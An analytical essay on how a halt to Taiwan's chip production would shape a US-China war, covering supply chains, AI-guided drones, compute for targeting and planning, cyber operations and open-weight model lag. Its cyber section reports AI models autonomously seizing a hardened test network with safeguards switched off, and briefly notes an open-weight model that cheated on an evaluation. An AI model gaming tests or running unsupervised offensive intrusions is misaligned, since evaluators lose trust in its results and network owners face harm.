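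GlobalFoundries has since won its own ten-year, $3.1 billion contract, Munoz reports in *US DoD signs billion-dollar semiconductor deal*. Its plant in Malta, New York, is the most advanced trusted foundry producing at scale for the military, according to ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge*, but its processes stop at 12 nm. The government has also awarded Intel $3 billion to make newer chips for defence under the Secure Enclave programme. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) explains that the Pentagon could not justify the cost of building its own leading-edge fab, because it needs many kinds of chips in small numbers.

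Trusted foundries made only about 2 percent of the chips in military systems as of 2021, according to Aviation Week. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), an audit for Congress, reports a larger share by spending. The Pentagon bought $1.3 billion worth of microcircuits between 2020 and 2024, including more than $400 million worth from trusted suppliers. Both figures can be right, because trusted chips are expensive and the $1.3 billion excludes most of the chips that contractors buy and build into weapons.

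The Pentagon does not know where all of those other chips come from. Officials have been tracing the F-35's suppliers since 2020. By April 2025 they knew the country of origin for the first two tiers of suppliers on 30,000 of the aircraft's 40,000 parts. For the companies further down, which provide components and raw materials, they knew it in fewer than a tenth of cases. GAO also repeats a Pentagon estimate that 88 percent of microelectronics production and 98 percent of packaging and testing take place overseas, but the estimate covers all chips, not only military ones.

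The best-documented military dependence on TSMC is for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). Aviation Week reports that certain advanced types used in defence come only from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. American officials were already pressing TSMC in 2020 to make military chips in the United States, according to HotHardware's *TSMC Under U.S. Pressure As Chip Supplier For Lockheed F-35 Lightning II*.

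TSMC's Arizona site does little to solve this problem. Its first fab runs a 4 nm process, while many FPGAs already in weapons use 28 nm or 16 nm. TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, runs processes much closer to those and would be a better substitute, though engineers would still have to retest the chips. Losing Taiwan could plausibly delay new aircraft and some missiles by a year or more once contractors had used up their stocks. That delay would be serious in a long war, but it would not come close to disarming the country.

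### What would run short first

In a long war over Taiwan, American weapons factories would probably run short of cheap parts first, because China would stop its own exports too. China made 34 percent of the world's mature-node chips in 2024, according to figures the Congressional Research Service cites, and the agency thinks the share could pass 38 percent by 2030. *Chained to China*, part of a report to Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, forecasts 47 percent by 2027. That forecast assumes every announced production line opens, which is unlikely.

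American companies don't yet buy many of these chips directly. In a government survey in January 2024, only 2.8 percent of the mature-node chips that manufacturers used came from Chinese-owned foundries. But over two-thirds of their products contained at least one chip made in China, and most products known to have defence uses probably did too. A single missing chip can stop an assembly line, as carmakers found in 2021. However, many of these parts are standard enough that another company could supply them, and American fabs made 12 percent of the world's mature-node chips in 2023.

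The analytics company Govini estimated that more than 40 percent of the chips in American military systems come from chipmakers with Chinese suppliers. The estimate includes every chipmaker that buys any components, equipment or services from a Chinese company, so it doesn't show how many chips an embargo would stop. From 2027, an American law bars the government from buying chips made by SMIC and two Chinese memory makers, or products that contain those chips. Many defence suppliers will have trouble complying because they don't know where their chips come from.

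Every chip also needs a circuit board to connect it to the rest of the device. China produced between 51 and 55 percent of the world's boards in 2023, and 67 percent of the dense, many-layered kind used in advanced electronics. The commission warns in its summary that losing Chinese boards would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors, including some related to defence. But in its detailed analysis, it expects a ban on direct sales of bare boards to cause only local and brief disruption, because American factories use few of them and could buy them elsewhere.

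That reassurance is weaker in a war over Taiwan. China supplied 30.3 percent of American imports of bare boards in 2024, and Taiwan, the next largest supplier, provided 29.2 percent. A war could cut off both at once. Manufacturers usually design each board for one product, so they can't replace it with a similar one from a warehouse. Boards made for weapons are safer, since American export rules keep most of them out of Chinese factories, but military equipment also contains ordinary commercial electronics.

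Packaging is another weak point. China had 30 percent of the world's capacity for packaging and testing chips in 2022, while the United States had 4 percent. A chip made in an American fab may still go to Asia to be packaged. Malaysia and Thailand have large packaging industries and could take over some of the work if ships and aircraft could still reach them. Of all these parts, I expect custom boards to run short first and ordinary chips last, because factories can draw on stocks of ordinary chips and switch to substitutes.

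Radar makers face a separate problem with specialised materials. Newer radars use gallium nitride, often on a base of silicon carbide, and China restricts exports of gallium. Chinese companies also sell blank silicon carbide wafers for as little as $500, a third of what the American company Wolfspeed charges. Wolfspeed's share of the world market fell from 62 percent in 2021 to 33 percent in 2023, so the United States is losing market share in a material its weapons use.

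### What China's weapons use

Public evidence about Chinese weapons is much thinner. According to a Financial Times report relayed in Wccftech's *TSMC’s Semiconductors Ending up in Chinese Missile Guidance Systems Aimed at Taiwan*, an American official told Taiwanese diplomats during the first Trump administration that TSMC chips bought by Huawei were ending up in missiles aimed at Taiwan. The official worked for a government that wanted tighter controls on such sales, and the report doesn't identify the chips or the missiles. The evidence is firmer for computers used by the military than for chips inside weapons. In 2021 Washington blacklisted Phytium, a Chinese company whose processors TSMC made, for helping to build supercomputers that China's armed forces used.

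China could probably replace most of the ordinary chips in its weapons more easily than the United States could. It has a large mature-node chip industry, more than half of the world's circuit-board production, and 7 nm-class processes at SMIC. It may still depend on foreign suppliers for some specialised parts, but outsiders don't know how many such parts there are or how large its stocks are.

Russia's chip industry is far weaker than China's, but its engineers have kept improving the Geran drone under sanctions, replacing an Iranian flight controller with a Russian one and adding Chinese antennas and radios. China could presumably keep producing simple drones without Taiwanese chips.

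### Drones that recognise targets

In a small weapon, target recognition is the task most likely to need a modern processor. In Ukraine, the common form is "last-mile targeting". The pilot selects an object on a video screen, and the drone tracks it and flies towards it even if jamming cuts the radio link. This takes fairly simple machine vision, according to the Kyiv Independent, and the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells small vision modules for about $70.

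Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets so that the models can run on compact chips, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Training may take a bigger computer, but the drone only has to run the finished model. Many drones with autonomous functions run on Raspberry Pi and similar boards, according to *Ukranian Drones*, a reposted account of visits to manufacturers and test ranges.

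According to the CSIS report, as quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the number of drones an army needs for each hit falls from about seven to fewer than two. These figures are wartime estimates rather than results from a controlled test, and the benefit should be smaller where there is little jamming.

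Some Russian drones need less human control. The V2U can search for and select its own targets, according to Ukrainian military intelligence. It uses Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots, on a Chinese circuit board (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025). Ukrainian intelligence also found a Jetson Orin in a newer version of the Shahed (Ukrinform, *New deadly Shaheds now fitted with camera, AI*). The Nvidia computers reached Russia despite Western sanctions.

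Samsung, not TSMC, makes the Orin chip, using an 8 nm process (Ditty, 2022, *NVIDIA Orin System-on-Chip*). The process counts as state of the art in the Pentagon's grouping, but it doesn't use EUV and is several generations behind the leading edge. SMIC could probably make something similar for China with its 7 nm-class processes. Weapons that run larger models might need newer chips. Nvidia's successor to Orin, Jetson Thor, uses the Blackwell design, so it depends on TSMC.

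Even large numbers of such drones would need little of the world's chip capacity. If each drone carried a 400-square-millimetre processor, which is large for a drone, a wafer would yield about 100 working chips, and a million drones would need about 10,000 wafers. A fab making 30,000 wafers a month, the output TSMC planned in 2022 for its first Phoenix fab, could make them in about ten days.

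## What AI computing power adds in a short war and a long one

Few weapons need advanced chips, but armed forces also use AI that runs in data centres. A year after Taiwan's output stopped, the United States would have about six times China's AI computing power. The military value of that lead depends on how much computing power each task takes. Many tasks take so little that a country with a tenth of its rival's stock could still do them. China's stock at the end of 2026 is roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, so a task that occupied 100,000 of them would use 2 percent.

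### Sorting intelligence and choosing targets

Satellites, drones and listening posts collect far more data than analysts can look at. AI models can search this data for signs of a missile launcher or a ship, compare them with older reports, and suggest what to hit first. The main American system for this is Maven, which the software company Palantir supplies. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American army corps using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that took some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The comparison rests on exercises, so it is only a rough guide to a real war.

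American forces used AI in the 2026 war with Iran. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded them, said AI tools helped his staff sift through large amounts of data in seconds while people made the final decisions. But American planners had studied Iran's bases for years, so the pace of the opening strikes is a poor measure of what AI added. A better test would be how much AI helps find ships and launchers that keep moving, as China's would.

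Analyzing drone video takes modest computing power. Suppose 10,000 drones send video at once and a model checks ten frames a second from each. If one H100 can check 1,000 frames a second with a small model, the job takes 100 H100s. A larger model that could describe each scene might need 100,000, which would still be only 2 percent of China's stock. More computing power would let the United States use larger models on more of its data, but China could do the basic work with much less than it has.

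Both sides would probably run short of weapons before targets. Park (2026), in *Munition Inventories*, found that a few types of American munitions were critically short in November, as President Trump considered resuming the war with Iran. A better list of targets wouldn't relieve such a shortage, though it would be valuable for choosing where to send the last missiles.

### Planning and logistics

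In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, software produced ten possible plans within seconds, while human planners took about 16 minutes to produce three. Robert Claude, an American general involved in the work, said the software's plans were not all workable. The speed is still useful if officers can spot the bad plans quickly. A few hundred processors could probably serve a large headquarters, so a country with a tenth of the computing power would lose little in planning.

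A side with more computing power could simulate each plan thousands of times. But simulations depend on guesses about what the enemy will do and how well untested weapons will work, and running more simulations doesn't improve those guesses.

Similarly, in logistics, software can predict which parts will fail and plan routes around a damaged port, but someone still has to make the parts. *Can America sustain a war with China?* (Razdan, 2026) reports that a government audit found too few American refuelling aircraft available for duty because of age, missing spare parts and other maintenance problems. Fighters based far from Taiwan would depend on those aircraft.

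### Cyber operations

In 2026, AI models have improved most visibly in cyber operations. Much of the evidence comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks that testers build for a model to attack. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that the UK's AI Security Institute had based on a small, weakly defended company.

The AI Security Institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate weakness for the model to find. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’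 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The head of the institute said his team had expected the range to hold for much longer.

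Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons for caution: the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The missing safeguards would matter little in a war, since a government could run a model without them. The absence of defenders matters much more, because a military network has people who look for intruders and can disconnect machines. Some of the most important military systems also have no internet connection.

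The security firm Irregular found more limits when it measured how often models achieved a set goal against real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 39 percent of hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on 17 percent, but neither solved any in the "Elite" category. Well-protected systems can evidently still resist a model that beats the hardest simulated company network.

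Even so, when each run costs so little, having a strong model may matter more than having the most computing power. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $168 covers about 67 hours. At that rate, 50,000 H100-equivalents, a hundredth of China's stock, could carry out about 18,000 such runs a day. The institute's figure is a price for using the model, so the actual amount of computing could differ by several times, but even if each run needed ten times as much, the same processors could carry out 1,800 a day. A cyber command would probably run out of worthwhile targets, and of people to make use of the access, before it ran out of processors.

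Extra computing power helps most against targets that usually resist. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 percent, 100 attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts are almost certain to produce one. Ten times the computing power helps, but the weaker side already has a good chance. If *p* is 0.01 percent, the chances are 1 percent with 100 attempts and 9.5 percent with 1,000, so the side with more computing power is nearly ten times as likely to succeed. In practice, attempts are not independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly for the same reason. If it lacks a necessary skill, as it may in Irregular's Elite challenges, more attempts will not help.

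Defence probably needs more computing power than attack, because a defender has to check all the software it relies on, while an attacker needs only one usable flaw. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The American lead in computing power would help defenders find such flaws, but the owners of power stations and ports often take months to install the fixes.

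The war in Ukraine suggests that cyberattacks are most useful at the start. On the day of the 2022 invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's armed forces relied on. Ukraine soon had replacements from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. In 2015, a cyberattack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainian customers for a few hours, but since 2022 Russia has caused far longer power cuts with missiles and drones. A cyberattack on Taiwan or on American bases could be very damaging if it delayed the response to an invasion by a few days. In a long war, defenders would have time to repair the damage and fix the weaknesses that the attackers had used.

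### The lag between open and closed models

China could do much of this without access to OpenAI's models. It has strong open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers learned in training. Anyone with enough processors can run these models, and no foreign company can switch them off.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

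The lag is longer for cyber operations. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, with earlier closed models.

| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General | Best models since January 2026 | Four months on average | Epoch AI |
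| Cyber | GLM-5.3 | Six to seven months | Barry |

Other tests of GLM-5.3 fit the longer estimate. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of the firm Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Closed models began a similar progression with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. In a separate test of finding software flaws, code that GLM-5.3 remembered from training contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so the model may do worse on military software it has never seen.

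A lag of six or seven months matters because the best models went from beating a small, weakly defended network to beating a hardened one in about eight months. If a war began now, China's open models would probably be good enough to attack badly protected companies, including some that supply American forces, but less reliable against the best-defended networks. The attacks would still be cheap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could produce a working attack on widely used software with about $1,000 of computing.

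These lags compare only public models. Chinese companies may keep better ones for their own use or the government's, and American companies certainly test models before releasing them. War could lengthen the lag. Training a strong model takes far more computing power than using it for one military operation, and Chinese developers would lose the processors they rent abroad. If they train their models on the answers of American ones, as American companies allege, they could lose that source too. China would keep the models it already had, which would be enough for a short war.

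### Designing and training autonomous weapons

AI guidance has already made small drones much more effective in Ukraine, and the onboard chip is usually cheap. Engineers use data centres earlier, to train the model and test it in simulation.

Training a model to recognise vehicles from the air needs little computing power by the standards of the AI industry. Ukraine had collected about two million hours of drone video by the end of 2024, according to Reuters. At one frame a second, that is 7.2 billion images. If an H100 can process 1,000 a second, one processor would need about 2,000 hours to go through them once. Training might require a hundred passes and three times as much work per image, which comes to 600,000 processor-hours. A thousand H100s would finish in 25 days, and 10,000 in less than three.

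Finishing in three days instead of 25 could matter when the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and jamming. But a country with a tenth of America's computing power could easily set aside 10,000 processors for this. China would be more likely to run short of realistic data than of processors, because its forces have not fought a major war since 1979. American forces have more combat experience, but little of it was against an enemy with China's weapons.

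Simulating thousands of cooperating drones, or designing new aircraft and materials, could use much more computing power. The American lead might be valuable there, though engineers would have to build and test the results before anyone could use them. Taylor-Kale, in *America's Arsenal Problem*, argues that the wars in Ukraine and Iran have shown that American weapons stocks are depleted and that the country urgently needs cheap weapons that use AI. Those weapons will help in a war only if factories can produce them in large numbers.

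### A war of weeks

New AI processors would add almost nothing to a war that ended within two months, because chips started after it began would not be finished in time. A blockade might last longer, as it did in one of Cancian and Heginbotham's war games, which ran 20 weeks, but that is still too short for new fabs to matter. Both sides would fight with the weapons and computing power they already had.

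Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023), in *The First Battle of the Next War*, ran 24 war games for CSIS about an invasion set in 2026, each covering about a month. Each game began with a Chinese bombardment that destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. Chinese troops always got ashore, but China could land only about 8,000 on the first day, compared with the 90,000 the Allies landed in Normandy in 1944. To win, China had to capture a port or an airfield and have it working before American, Japanese and Taiwanese attacks sank the ships supplying its troops.

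In most of the war games, the invasion of Taiwan failed, with heavy losses on all sides. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships. Ninety percent of the aircraft losses happened on the ground. In three weeks, American forces suffered about half as many casualties as in 20 years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Cancian and colleagues found four conditions necessary for defeating the invasion. Taiwan's army had to hold its lines. American forces had to join the fighting quickly, because China surrounded the island and nobody could send in supplies the way Ukraine's partners have by land. American aircraft had to be able to fight from bases in Japan. The United States also needed enough long-range anti-ship missiles to hit the Chinese fleet from beyond the range of its defences.

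None of these conditions concerns computing power. This is limited evidence that computing power wouldn't matter, because the rules were based on past campaigns and data on weapons' performance, and so would capture little of the effect of a large advantage in AI. AI could well affect the conditions. For example, earlier warning would save some of the aircraft parked at bases. If better tracking raised the share of anti-ship missiles that hit from 50 to 60 percent, the United States would benefit as much as if it had a fifth more missiles, starting on the first day.

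That would help considerably in a short war, because missiles would soon run out. In a series of CSIS games, American forces used up some of their long-range missiles after about a week. China would have similar reasons to improve its targeting, and much of its work would be easier, since the bases in Japan and Guam don't move. A seventh of America's computing power should be enough to track a few hundred important ships and aircraft. The outcome would depend much more on whose satellites and radars were still working than on who had more computing power.

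### A war of years

The war might continue past the first month, with neither side having won and neither willing to stop. CNAS (2023) describes how such a war becomes protracted. Both sides reach exhaustion, meaning they have used up the forces they need for large offensives. Before they can fight on, they need sanctuary, meaning enough safety from attack to rebuild.

RAND's *Thinking Through Protracted War with China* explores wars that last longer than military planners usually assume. The Taipei Times summarised its nine scenarios in 2025, two of which involve Taiwan. In the first, an invasion ends in stalemate after catastrophic losses, and each side fires missiles at the other's civilian infrastructure to break its will. In the second, China blockades the island. The United States supplies it with an airlift larger than the Berlin airlift of 1948 and joins its allies in cutting off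 oil shipments to China.

The scenarios show how the value of computing power could change, though they are not forecasts. If the fighting becomes a contest of endurance, replacing ships, generators and missiles matters more than having a better targeting model. Greitens (2025) lists several ways a protracted war could come about and argues that early decisions would shape its later stages. For example, strikes on factories or power stations in the first weeks could determine what each side can build years later.

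The United States would be slow to replace its weapons. Some important missiles take three to four years to produce, and there are no quick fixes, according to CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* A Council on Foreign Relations report from August 2026 says the United States relies on complicated weapons that were not designed for mass production. In *The Arsenal of Democracy*, Freymann and Halem (2025) blame the weakening of deterrence on this lack of industrial capacity rather than on a failure to innovate. The US Navy estimates that China can build more than 200 times as many tonnes of ships a year as the United States.

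A long war would also allow time for new fabs to open and for research to produce results. AI could help engineers design weapons that are easier to make, find faults on production lines and discover substitutes for missing materials. The United States would start with much more computing power for this work than China, but after five years it could have only about one and a half times as much if China's output doubled every year and the fabs in Arizona produced as much as they plausibly could.

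It is hard to say how much faster AI would make weapons production. Suppose designing a missile takes a year and building the factory and its supply chain takes three. If AI cuts the design time to a month, the whole project still takes more than three years. AI would have to speed up construction, machine tools and the training of workers to shorten the total time much. Countries with strong manufacturing, such as China, might benefit most from those improvements.

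### Computing power a government could actually use

Most AI processors in the United States belong to companies that use them for ordinary business. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies fill defence orders first, which can include orders for services such as cloud computing. Moving secret data into a commercial data centre requires secure connections, staff with clearances, and software that works there. Washington could arrange these quickly at some large sites that already serve the Pentagon, but more slowly at the rest.

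Companies may also object to particular uses. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the act against Anthropic, which refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Such disputes would probably end faster in a war with China, but the armed forces could lose time if they had to change models mid-campaign.

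China's 2010 defence mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian property, and Chinese companies have fewer ways to resist than American ones. If the United States could direct a quarter of its computing power to the war and China three-quarters, a starting ratio of 72 to 10 would become 18 to 7.5, or 2.4 to 1. These shares are guesses, and the United States could raise its own as the war went on. But a slow mobilisation could waste much of a large American lead during the weeks when it might matter most.

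Limits on electricity and communications reduce the usable computing power further. Data centres' backup generators run only as long as their fuel lasts. Forces near Taiwan would also need a connection to computers thousands of kilometres away. In February 2023, Chinese ships were suspected of cutting both undersea cables to Taiwan's Matsu islands, which left residents with very slow internet for weeks. Satellites can replace some of that capacity, though Starlink failed across the Ukrainian front for about two and a half hours in July 2025. Live video from hundreds of drones needs far more bandwidth than a short written question. Armed forces therefore have good reason to carry smaller models with them, even if better ones are available in the United States.

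Data centres have already become targets. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, which disrupted banks and other customers. Ukraine had prepared for such attacks shortly before the 2022 invasion by changing its law to let the government move data to foreign clouds. One of Russia's early missiles then hit a government data centre. Copies abroad protect data well, but a large amount of computing work is harder to move when other data centres are full.

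Most American AI data centres are far beyond the reach of the drones that hit Amazon's. To attack them, China would have to use long-range missiles, which could start a nuclear war, or try sabotage and cyberattacks. Transformers and power lines may be easier to damage than the buildings. American bombers and missiles can reach China's data centres, but Cancian and colleagues advise Washington not to plan on striking the mainland, because of the risk of escalation. If both governments held back, their data centres would be protected in a way that Taiwan's fabs are not.

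A general model also has to be adapted for military work. It needs secret information about enemy equipment, and operators need to know how it behaves when the enemy feeds it false data. Adapting an existing model takes far less computing power than training it did. But testing takes time, and a force that had not tested its model before the war might not trust the output.

### Could AI improve fast enough to decide the war?

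The best argument that computing power would be decisive is that AI might improve itself during the war. Suppose AI systems do nearly all AI research, and the speed of research rises with the square root of the computing power available. Six times as much computing power would then make American research about 2.4 times as fast as China's. This is close to the gap in *AI 2027*, where AI speeds up research 25-fold at the leading American company and tenfold at its Chinese rival. At those rates, six months of war would give the United States 12.5 years of progress at the old pace and China five years.

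Progress on that scale could have military effects without any new factories. Better models might break into networks that current ones cannot, find submarines in old sensor data, or provide improved guidance software for drones already at the front. The government could also move processors from civilian work to the leading laboratories. A war that stopped chip production would not prevent any of this, at least for a few years. Washington might enter the war with a decisive system close to completion.

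The experience of 2026 counts against this theory, though not conclusively, since a sevenfold advantage in computing power has kept America's public models only about three months ahead of China's on general tests. The gap could widen in a war if AI took over the research and Chinese developers found it harder to copy American methods. But the supply of chips has driven much of the recent progress, so stopping it might slow American research just when the theory requires it to accelerate. China could also steal the resulting models, which would be useful even on its smaller stock of processors.

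The best argument that computing power would not be decisive is that better software cannot make up for a lack of missiles or for ships that can't reach Taiwan. Russia and Ukraine have become leaders in drone warfare through experience at the front and mass production of cheap equipment, with very little AI computing power. American forces had far more AI than Iran and still used up munitions that will take years to replace. Even a large American advantage in AI would depend on weapons, sensors and people that China could attack.

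This argument is strongest for a war in the next year or two and weakest for cyber operations, where better software can have an effect without new weapons. If models keep improving as quickly as they did between April and December 2026, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal in the first days of a war. The effect would depend mainly on who had the better model and had already prepared to use it, more than on the number of processors, because even China's smaller stock could run thousands of attacks a day.
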